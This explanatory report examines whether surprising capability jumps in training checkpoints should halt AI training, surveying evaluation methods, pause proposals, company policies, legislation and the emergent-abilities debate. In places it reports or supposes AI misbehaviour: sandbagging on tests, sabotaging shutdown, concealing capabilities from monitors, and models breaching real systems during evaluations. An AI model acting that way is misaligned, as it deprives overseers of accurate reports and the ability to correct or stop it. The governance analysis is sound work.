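# Unexpected capability jumps in training checkpoints as grounds for an immediate halt

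## What are capability jumps and checkpoint evaluations?

A capability jump is a gain in what an AI model can do that is unusually large compared with the model's earlier scores or its developers' forecasts. Developers find these jumps through checkpoint evaluations, which test copies of the model saved partway through training. Some proposals for governing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models, which only a few companies can afford to build) would treat a jump as a reason to stop training immediately, even if nobody has shown that the model can do anything dangerous. Whether stopping makes sense depends a good deal on how training works and what tests of an unfinished model can reveal.

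### From pretraining to the RL stage

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, and training is the process that adjusts them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text and code to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer it or write more questions in the same style, since both are plausible continuations.

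Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and, most important here, reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. Sometimes people judge the outputs, but for maths and code a program can check whether the answer is right or the software passes its tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that since the start of 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from bigger pretraining runs alone. A model can therefore improve a lot after pretraining has finished, and a rule that covers only pretraining would miss those gains.

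During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a policy paper by 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, notes that companies commonly do this to see how training is going. It suggests that regulators might sensibly require safety assessments partway through as well. Training can also resume from a checkpoint, so a developer can stop a run without throwing the work away.

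### Loss, scaling laws and scores

During pretraining, the number that developers watch is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not trained on. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* tokens the loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Raise that probability to one half and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. (Another name for the same quantity is log-perplexity.)

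A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to models of several sizes and use to predict the loss, or sometimes a test score, of a bigger one. A common form is L(C) = L₀ + bC⁻ᶜ, where C is the compute used for training, L₀ is the loss that would remain however much compute was used, and b and c are constants fitted to the data. If c were 0.05, ten times the compute would shrink the gap between the loss and L₀ by about 11%.

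People care about loss mainly because of downstream capability, which is performance on a task that matters to someone, such as fixing a bug or breaking into a server. Scaling curves are much less useful for predicting this capability than for predicting loss. Anderljung and colleagues accept that scaling laws predict loss reliably, but they call loss an unreliable predictor of performance on individual tasks. Most of the argument about capability jumps concerns this gap between predicting loss and predicting task performance.

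Researchers also use summary measures of downstream capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score. A time horizon, the measure associated with the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take such a person two hours.

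### Testing an unfinished model

In a checkpoint evaluation, testers run a saved copy of a model's weights through a set of tasks and compare the score with a forecast or with the score of an earlier checkpoint or older model. The difficult part is elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look weak.

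Raw pretraining checkpoints are the hardest to test for agentic capabilities, because they have not been trained to follow instructions. Agent tests normally place the model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it the task, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. These scaffolds are designed for models that understand chat and tool formats. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that base models placed in them often produce malformed or unstable output. A developer could fine-tune each checkpoint first, but that costs money every time and changes the model being tested. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, similarly warns that a benchmark might not be informative on an early-stage model before fine-tuning.

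Qin and colleagues got around this by having the base model continue a text, which base models do well. They wrote the task up as a log of commands and results and supplied the first three steps from an instruction-trained model's attempt, after checking that those steps did not give the solution away. If the base model tried to submit without editing anything, or repeated the same command, it got one hint and no further help. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, six openly available base models solved between 7% and 38% of tasks per attempt with one scaffold.

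However, the test set-up alone can change the score substantially. One of those models, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, solved 21.85% of the tasks in a scaffold called SWE-agent and 32.95% in another called OpenHands. An evaluator who switched scaffolds between two checkpoints could record an eleven-point "jump" even though the model hadn't changed. Base scores can also greatly understate what a model will do later. The MiMo-V2.5 base model solved 37.7% of the tasks, and its post-trained version solved 74%. The two versions ran under different set-ups, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of post-training alone, but evaluators still shouldn't treat a base checkpoint's score as the limit of what the model can do.

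Later checkpoints are easier to instruct, but a safety-trained model may refuse a dangerous task that it could perform. Developers therefore keep versions without the safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes one such "helpful-only" version, along with snapshots (Anthropic's word for checkpoints) from various points in training. Anthropic generally evaluates several of these, then bases its final risk judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

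### What "jump" can mean

The term "capability jump" can refer to three different events. A score can rise sharply between two checkpoints of the same training run. A finished model can score far above the previous generation's finished model. A score can also land well above a forecast recorded in advance.

Suppose three developers each train a model and test it at four checkpoints on the same benchmark, scored from 0 to 100. The figures are invented.

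| | Previous model | Checkpoints 1 to 4 | Forecast for checkpoint 4 | Largest rise between checkpoints | Gain over previous model | Forecast miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 60 | 20, 25, 57, 62 | 61 | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| Run B | 30 | 30, 40, 50, 60 | 59 | 10 | 30 | 1 |
| Run C | 60 | 32, 42, 52, 62 | 45 | 10 | 2 | 17 |

Run A's score rose sharply between its second and third checkpoints, but its developer had planned to add new training data then and expected the rise. Run B doubled the previous model's score in steady steps, on schedule. Run C also climbed steadily and ended only two points above its predecessor, but it was meant to be a small, cheap model, and its developer had forecast a score of only 45. Only Run C should have surprised anyone, even though its scores showed no sudden rise between checkpoints.

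Real cases are harder to interpret. Qin and colleagues also tested nine checkpoints of a model they had trained themselves. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 10.15% at the end of the second training stage to 27.30% at the end of the third, a large rise within a single run. But in the third stage the team also added transcripts of agents at work for the first time and quadrupled the length of text the model trained on at a time. The earlier checkpoint was therefore tested on inputs longer than any it had trained on. Some rise was to be expected, and without a recorded forecast we can't tell whether this one was larger than it should have been.

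Epoch AI's ECI shows roughly how much capability rises between model generations. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, scores 158.55. Smaller differences can fall within the measurement error. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.07 and GPT-5.3 Codex 156.22, and each score is within the other's uncertainty range.

### Level triggers and surprise triggers, holds and halts

A level trigger is one kind of condition for stopping a training run. It is met when a model reaches a stated capability, whether or not anyone expected it to. "Stop if the model can help a novice build a biological weapon" is an example. Anderljung and colleagues cite another, from a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that AI companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The safety frameworks that several companies have published mostly use level triggers,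 with dangerous capabilities specified in advance.

A surprise trigger stops training when a gain exceeds the forecast, whatever level the model has reached. In the invented example, it would stop Run C at a score of 62 but let Run B continue at 60, although the two models are about equally capable. It would not stop a model that crossed a dangerous threshold as forecast.

To work, a surprise trigger needs a forecast made before the test, a margin of error around that forecast, and a test set-up that stays the same from one checkpoint to the next. It also needs a rule for unexpectedly low scores. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that these may deserve a closer look, since they can point to a broken test or to a model that is underperforming on purpose.

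A capability jump can trigger either a hold or an indefinite halt. A hold is a short, reversible stop while someone checks the result. The developer keeps the checkpoint, reruns the tests, perhaps tries harder tasks, and then decides whether to resume training. According to the Forum, automated benchmark comparisons take days, and assessments of whether a model has a specific dangerous skill take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings raise questions. An indefinite halt has no fixed end. Someone must decide what evidence would allow training to restart, which is hard if the only reason for stopping was a surprising score.

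### The argument from unexpected capabilities

Anderljung and colleagues describe an "Unexpected Capabilities Problem", the best-known early statement of why surprising capabilities should worry regulators. They note that overall performance, as measured by loss, has improved smoothly as developers add compute, data and model size, but that specific abilities, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, can improve quite suddenly. Researchers dispute whether such abilities really appear suddenly or only seem to under certain scoring methods. Anderljung and colleagues add that a general-purpose model might be good at so many tasks that nobody can test them all.

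The uncertainty continues after training. Users have found that asking a model to reason step by step makes it better at solving problems, and access to tools such as a calculator or a search engine can raise performance further without changing the weights. A developer might therefore release a model without knowing what it can do. The authors worry about this partly because others may copy or steal a model before anybody learns that it is dangerous, and theft can happen before release.

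This is a serious argument for testing models hard and early, and Anderljung and colleagues mostly use it that way. They also suggest avoiding large jumps between models, but they would measure a jump by the computing power used in training, which a regulator can check in advance. Before a training run begins, they want developers to predict the model's capabilities from small-scale experiments and perhaps schedule more frequent checkpoint tests. They do not propose halting a run because a score exceeded its forecast.

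Their argument justifies such a halt only with extra steps, some of which look shaky. The sudden gains they list are in harmless skills. They also conflate two worries, that a dangerous ability may arrive unpredicted and that it may go undetected. A halt triggered by surprising scores can help only with the first, because an ability that no test detects produces no surprising score. And if performance on a specific task is as hard to predict as they say, forecasts will often be wrong for harmless models, and a rule based on missed forecasts will halt their training too.

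The case for an immediate halt needs the claim that a model doing better than anyone forecast is good evidence that it is dangerous. The Unexpected Capabilities Problem does not itself establish this.

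## Do any rules or proposals make surprise a reason to stop?

Two proposals make surprise a reason to stop, and both are posts on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety. The other texts below mostly use a stated level of capability as the trigger, and one bill in the US Congress uses an incident. Several still mention surprise, usually as a reason to test or plan ahead.

### Pausing when a model fails a danger test

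Alaga and Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, share Anderljung and colleagues' worry that dangerous abilities may appear unpredictably as developers scale models up. Their paper *Coordinated pausing* (2023) proposes a five-step scheme.

1. The developer, or an outside organisation, tests a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If the model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to those already released, and publishes no related research.
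3. The developer or a third party tells other developers, who pause work on their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes only when the developers have reached certain safety thresholds.

In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the trigger is the level of dangerous capability a model reaches, not how surprising it is, so a model that did unexpectedly well at poetry or algebra would not stop the work. They say that deciding what counts as failure is one of the hardest parts of the scheme, and they leave it open. They want the bar to be very high because a pause is so intrusive, but a bar that is too high would let dangerous models through.

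The four versions Alaga and Schuett consider differ in who decides on a pause. In the loosest, developers pause voluntarily and only public pressure holds them to it. The others are an agreement among developers, a single auditor who tests several companies' models, and a legal duty to test and pause. Antitrust law is a particular problem because competitors would be agreeing with each other to stop work.

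The third step would require a developer to stop because a rival's similar model had failed a test, even if its own model had passed every one. Alaga and Schuett suggest architecture, size, training data and compute as possible measures of similarity, but they set no threshold for how similar the models must be. Frontier models may well resemble one another on all four, so a broad reading could stop all frontier developers over one bad result.

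### Stopping on a jump

Hillebrandt's *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (2023) comes closest to proposing an immediate halt. His main concern is better algorithms and data, because a developer can measure exactly how much computing power a run uses but can't be nearly as sure how much a new method will improve the model. He proposes that a developer with a new method start with far less compute than the frontier model used, then pause and compare the new model with the old one. In his example, the pause comes at 10¹⁹ FLOPs (floating-point operations, the calculations chips perform). If the new model is already much better than the old frontier model, he expects large jumps ahead and thinks the developer could stop there.

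Hillebrandt suggests testing models during training at intervals that shorten exponentially after 10²² FLOPs. Training would stop automatically if the scores showed a discontinuity, or if early scores suggested that the model would end up far beyond the frontier. He also wants a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOPs, whatever the tests show.

Hillebrandt's rule compares a model with its own earlier checkpoints and with the frontier, and ignores the developer's forecast. Of the invented runs in the previous section, Run A would stop because it gained 32 points between two checkpoints, although its developer had planned for the gain. Run B might stop too, if its predecessor was the frontier model, because its first checkpoint already matched that model's final score. Run C, the only one that far exceeded its forecast, would continue because it rose steadily and finished just two points above its predecessor.

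Hillebrandt does give a reason to treat a jump as a warning in itself. A model might be sandbagging, meaning that it deliberately scores below its real ability, and a sudden rise could be the point at which it stops holding back. But the rise could also come from a change of scaffold, which moved one model's score by eleven points in tests by Qin and colleagues. Hillebrandt also warns that coarse scoring, such as giving no credit for partly correct answers, can make steady progress look sudden. His proposed statistical correction for running many tests deals with chance results but can't fix a badly designed test. An automatic stop would apply regardless of the cause.

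Hillebrandt wants free software that runs on cloud providers' servers and warns anyone training a model. He wants governments to require everyone to use it, and thinks regulators would ideally run the tests themselves. He gives no condition for restarting training.

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* proposes an annual cycle in which unexpected behaviour could halt a training run or prevent a model's approval. Each company would first register a plan with a regulator, describing how it expects its model to behave and setting clear criteria for halting the run if something unexpected happens. On 1 January the regulator would raise the maximum size of a training run. Companies would submit models by 30 June to be considered together, and on 31 December the regulator would approve those that had behaved as expected and shown no evidence of misalignment, deception or unsafe behaviour.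 If no model passed, the regulator would delay the next increase in size.

Under this proposal, a company surprised by a model's capabilities during training would have to halt the run under its own criteria. The regulator could also withhold approval from a finished model that departed from the company's plan, even if it found nothing dangerous. The proposal's author sees this as a benefit, since companies that understand their models better will forecast better and break their plans less often.

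The plan would also reward vague forecasts, because it has no standard for how precise an expectation must be. A company that predicted everything from mediocre to superhuman performance would never be surprised. The regulator would have to spot and reject such forecasts. In the comments, the author doubts that regulators could reliably recognise a new algorithmic advance, and judging whether a company's forecast is honest seems at least as hard.

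The plan also assumes that AI progress is continuous enough for tests designed for one generation of models to work on the next. If so, big surprises should be rare and the halting criteria would seldom matter, but if not, the regulator's tests would become unreliable just when a model had done something unexpected. One commenter fears that the regulator would impose an unlimited pause near superintelligence, because every model would by then be at least somewhat dangerous. To limit the worst outcome to delay, the plan would deregulate models two or three generations old. But generations advance only when the regulator approves new models, so if it approved none, the older models would never become exempt.

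### Pacing by rate and by risk

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes four ways for the US government to slow frontier development. It followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies called for tools to control the pace of automated AI development.

- The simplest option is a temporary pause. The government could, for example, require companies to spend all their compute serving outside customers.
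- Under compute shares, a company might have to spend at least 70% of its compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes. That would leave 5% for making models more capable.
- A limit on AI research would let companies use only older models to automate their own research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- With a risk ceiling, independent assessors would estimate how much existential risk each company's operations create, and the government would set a maximum. One illustrative figure is 1% a month.

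None of these depends on a surprising score. In the group's model, compute shares begin once AI can fully automate software engineering, which is a level of capability. The government would then measure capability, perhaps with something like the ECI, and adjust the shares if they were not having the intended effect. This comes closest here to a trigger based on the rate of progress, but fast progress would lead to tighter limits, not necessarily a stop.

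Surprise is relevant only to the risk ceiling. The group thinks companies might need explicit contingency plans in case a training run produces a more capable model than expected, and internal governance strong enough to enforce them. An assessor who trusted neither the plans nor the governance could judge the company riskier. This seems a better use of surprise than Hillebrandt's automatic stop, because a company could decide beforehand which unexpected results call for a hold, which call for more tests and which don't matter. The drawback is that the scheme depends heavily on the assessors. AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure them, and admits that a poor version of the scheme could crowd out rules that are harder to game.

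Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a pause triggered by the size of a capability gain, whether or not anyone expected it. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to improve later ones.

### What the companies have promised

The companies' own policies rely mainly on capability levels. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve policies that were public in December 2025. Nine define capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI define thresholds and have conditions for halting deployment, but METR doesn't list either among the companies with conditions for halting development.

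The thresholds describe harm that a model could help cause. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in 2026, set one threshold at significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On Microsoft's scale, which runs from low to critical, a model rated critical might significantly lower the barriers for a low-skilled person to make a known weapon of this kind.

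Crossing a threshold usually obliges the company to add safeguards rather than stop training, and a halt becomes possible if the safeguards fall short. Meta's policy is to stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its "High" threshold, and appropriate security controls during development. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it. Each company judges its own model against its own threshold, so it has a conflict of interest.

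Google DeepMind chooses its thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm. This is sensible, but a level trigger can't respond to a danger that nobody foresaw, because no threshold exists for it. A surprise trigger has the advantage of not needing a list of dangers. However, developers tend to build their dangerous-capability tests around the dangers they already have in mind, so a surprising result in general coding or mathematics might be the only hint of an unforeseen danger.

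OpenAI adopted the beta version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. It included forecasting and a process for identifying unknown risks, but its limits on developing and deploying models depended on the level of risk (OpenAI, 2023). The second version, from April 2025, concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the existing thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

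The same month, OpenAI stopped some work on an unreleased model called Astra because early test results were too strong to rule out the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. A rule that requires a halt when a company can't rule out a dangerous level will stop work much earlier than one that requires proof, but it will also stop work unnecessarily more often. Both rules depend on the model's capability level, not on whether the result was a surprise.

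Other controls apply without a trigger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes keeping models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research. It also describes testing models' alignment and closely monitoring their behaviour during internal use.

Later that month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a broader limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for restricting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes the limit as "evolving" because it could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. The first criteria would concern monitorability, meaning how well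 people can see and understand what a model is doing. OpenAI thinks perplexity, the measure behind loss, is the most promising basis for the thresholds when used alongside other tests.

They worry that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. A model could become that capable smoothly and as forecast, so a trigger based on capability level is the right choice for them. But Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea", and UA.News points out that OpenAI doesn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

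### What the laws require

Two of the legal texts that METR quotes also rest on capability thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 4.1, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Signatories may add other suitable metrics, so a company could presumably include missed forecasts, but only in addition to the capability tiers.

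California's SB 53 leaves more of the choice to developers. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines and assesses its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. If a company chose to include a rule that stopped training whenever a score beat its forecast by a set margin, it would have to comply with that rule, but few companies are likely to adopt one voluntarily.

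Congress has before it a bill with an entirely different trigger. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to act once a "covered incident" has occurred. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. An incident counts only if it happens outside red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or other structured testing, and it must involve at least one of the following:

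- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, which includes any case in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

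The bill applies to systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at market prices, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering such a system to others. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would carry out the order itself, and the government would get no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

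A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary gave no answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Penalties for disobeying an order could reach $20 million a day.

A surprising score on a checkpoint would not count as an incident, because the score would come from structured testing and the bill's list covers what a system does and doesn't mention how well it performs. The closest item on the list is concealing a capability. If a deployed model hid an ability from its monitors and someone later found it, the discovery would be a surprise, but the concealment would trigger the order. However, when writing the rules, the Secretary must consider requiring companies to have graduated measures that apply on evidence of a credible risk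 of an incident. A very unexpected test result could perhaps count as such evidence if the Secretary wrote the rule that way.

The bill's exclusion for testing may leave out too much, because it isn't clear whether it still applies once a model escapes from a test. Anthropic has found evidence that its models breached real systems during evaluations, according to Free Press Journal. The loss-of-control clause sets no minimum harm, so read literally it could cover an agent that pursued a trivial goal its operator hadn't intended, although any order would have to be proportionate.

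Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that kill-switch proposals leave it unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu and Moran's text specifies who, but it is much weaker on when a shutdown would be justified.

Of these texts, only Hillebrandt's post and *Rolling Thresholds* would make surprise alone enough to stop a run, and neither is binding. The table shows what would trigger action under each text and who would act.

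| Text | Trigger | Who acts | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett | Level: a failed danger test | The developer, then its rivals | No |
| Hillebrandt | Surprise: a discontinuity, or early scores pointing far past the frontier; also a compute ceiling | Automatic software or a regulator | No |
| *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* | Surprise: departure from a registered plan; also a size cap and safety tests | The developer during training, a regulator afterwards | No |
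| AI Futures Project | Level, rate of progress or estimated risk, depending on the option | The government, with outside auditors and assessors | No |
| Company policies in METR's comparison | Mostly level, combined with inadequate safeguards | The company | Yes, as company policy; some have changed since |
| OpenAI's evolving limit | Level | Not settled | No |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 4.1 | Level: tiers of capability | Companies that sign | Yes, voluntary |
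| California's SB 53 | Level: thresholds that the developer defines | The developer | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Incident | The Secretary of Homeland Security | No, a bill |

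## Do abilities appear suddenly, or do metrics make it look that way?

Stopping a training run over a surprising score makes most sense if dangerous abilities can arrive without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known evidence that abilities of any kind can do so. It plots eight skills, including two that Anderljung and colleagues later listed as sudden: unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. In 2023, three Stanford researchers argued that much of the suddenness came from how people had scored the models.

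### Scores that sit on the floor, then rise

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. When scores are plotted against training compute, they stay near the level of random guessing up to some scale, then rise well above it. The examples come from published results, and each point on the graphs is a separate finished model. The graphs therefore compare models of different sizes and don't show how any one model changed during training.

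The table gives the scale at which three kinds of ability first appeared. Parameters are the model's weights. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and Word in Context tests whether a model can tell what a word means from the text around it.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
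| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average over all subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Word in Context is the most instructive of these because experts misread the flat results. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and proposed trying a different design. Google then trained PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3. It still scored at chance with 62 billion parameters but did better than chance with 540 billion.

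However, the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 benchmarks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance, while GPT-3 at 175 billion and Google's older LaMDA at 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues think better training data may be one reason. A forecast based on compute alone would have predicted these abilities later than they appeared. Hillebrandt has a similar worry about new methods.

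### How 32 small steps make a leap

Wei and colleagues suspected that their own graphs had the problem Hillebrandt warns about, in which all-or-nothing scoring hides steady progress. They checked six of the BIG-Bench tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores had not yet risen. But this didn't let them predict when the scores would rise.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion into a model. Suppose the loss follows a smooth scaling law in the number of parameters N, with constants c and α, where α is negative:

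loss(N) = (N/c)^α

The probability of getting one token right is then

p = exp(−loss(N))

which creeps up towards 1. If an answer has k tokens and the test demands all of them, the model's accuracy is roughly

accuracy ≈ pᵏ

That assumes mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false but use as an approximation. Token edit distance gives partial credit by counting the tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the answer. It is about k(1 − p), so it falls linearly as p rises.

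Take a task with 32 steps, all of which must go right.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all 32 right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.4 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.2 | 3% |
| 95% | 1.6 | 19% |
| 98% | 0.64 | 52% |
| 99% | 0.32 | 72% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 80% to 90% halves the mistakes but adds only about three points to the final score, while raising it from 90% to 98% adds 49 points. A model at 80% would probably appear unable to do the task, since it has about a two-in-three chance of scoring zero on a test of 500 such tasks.

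The same arithmetic works backwards on real scores. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites results from Ganguli and colleagues on three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If each answer is treated as three independent digits, the cube root of each score gives an accuracy per digit of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The full score rose by about 6 points per doubling in model size between the two smaller models and about 19 points per doubling after that, which looks like a take-off. The per-digit score rose by about 19 points per doubling and then about 13. This is only a rough reconstruction, since the models' tokens don't line up neatly with digits, but it suggests that the smaller models were already learning to add.

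### What the three tests found

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their idea on four models from the GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When the answers had four or five digits, exact accuracy jumped as model size increased, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by token edit distance. When the researchers added many more test questions, all four models beat chance even on exact accuracy. The small models had been getting a few answers right, but too few for a short test to detect.

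Four models is not many, though. The largest is 26 times the size of the second largest, which has 6.7 billion parameters, so a smooth line between them is a guess about models that nobody tested.

The second test covered BIG-Bench. Using a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, Schaeffer and colleagues found that they appeared under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Two of those metrics, Exact String Match and Multiple Choice Grade, accounted for more than 92% of the abilities. Exact String Match gives a point only if the whole answer matches, and Multiple Choice Grade gives one only if the model puts its highest probability on the right option.

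The 92% reported by Schaeffer and colleagues is the share of claimed emergent abilities that rested on two all-or-nothing metrics, though people sometimes take it as the share shown to be illusions. If most BIG-Bench tasks use those metrics anyway, a high share is to be expected. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways and the jumps don't show up under the other metrics. They also rescored some of LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, and the jumps vanished. That is better evidence, but according to Berti and colleagues it covers just three tasks, one of which showed no jump under the original metric either.

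The third test produced jumps deliberately. The researchers trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the error fell steadily as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, an "ability" to rebuild images suddenly appeared. Networks that classified handwritten characters also showed a jump when they earned a point only for getting every character in a sequence right. So a metric can create a jump where the underlying skill improves smoothly. Researchers still have to check case by case whether a metric created a particular jump in a language model.

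Schaeffer and colleagues argue that some reported emergent abilities look like products of the analysis, but they don't claim that language models cannot have such abilities. Schaeffer went further in an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), saying that people can perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities, but his results don't support that conclusion.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

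Berti and colleagues think the mirage argument is weaker than it looks. One of their complaints is that token edit distance ignores the size of an error. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong although it is off by 7,000. That is a fair criticism of edit distance as a measure of arithmetic, but the metric still seems good enough for detecting that a model is getting closer to the right answer.

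Berti and colleagues also object that on Schaeffer and colleagues' own graphs, accuracy still goes from under 10% to nearly 100% between the smaller models and the largest, which the logarithmic scale makes look gentle. This is true, but Schaeffer and colleagues claim that someone with the right formula could have predicted the rise. A large rise can still be predictable, and only unpredictability matters for a trigger based on surprise.

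Sudden jumps are harder to attribute to the metric when they appear even with partial credit. Wei and colleagues found some tasks like this, and Berti and colleagues list four: modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table, translation between French and English, and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet. The translation result rests on BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share. Schaeffer and colleagues show in simulations that BLEU drops sharply when the error per token rises slightly, so the translation result is weaker evidence than it seems. Jumps on multiple-choice exams such as MMLU are also hard for them to explain, because the answer is a single letter and small errors can't pile up over a long chain of tokens.

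Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, studied exams of this kind with much finer data. They trained models of 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the checkpoints on 12 sets of tasks. On eight of them, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, and school maths problems in English and Chinese, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then its scores began to climb. All three sizes followed much the same curve, so scores depended on the loss and hardly at all on the size of the model.

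Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the right option stayed at the level of guessing until the same point. The Brier score improved earlier, but before the threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score of someone who knows nothing and gives each of four options a 25% chance. The early improvement probably came only from the models becoming less confident in wrong answers, which would not vindicate Schaeffer and colleagues.

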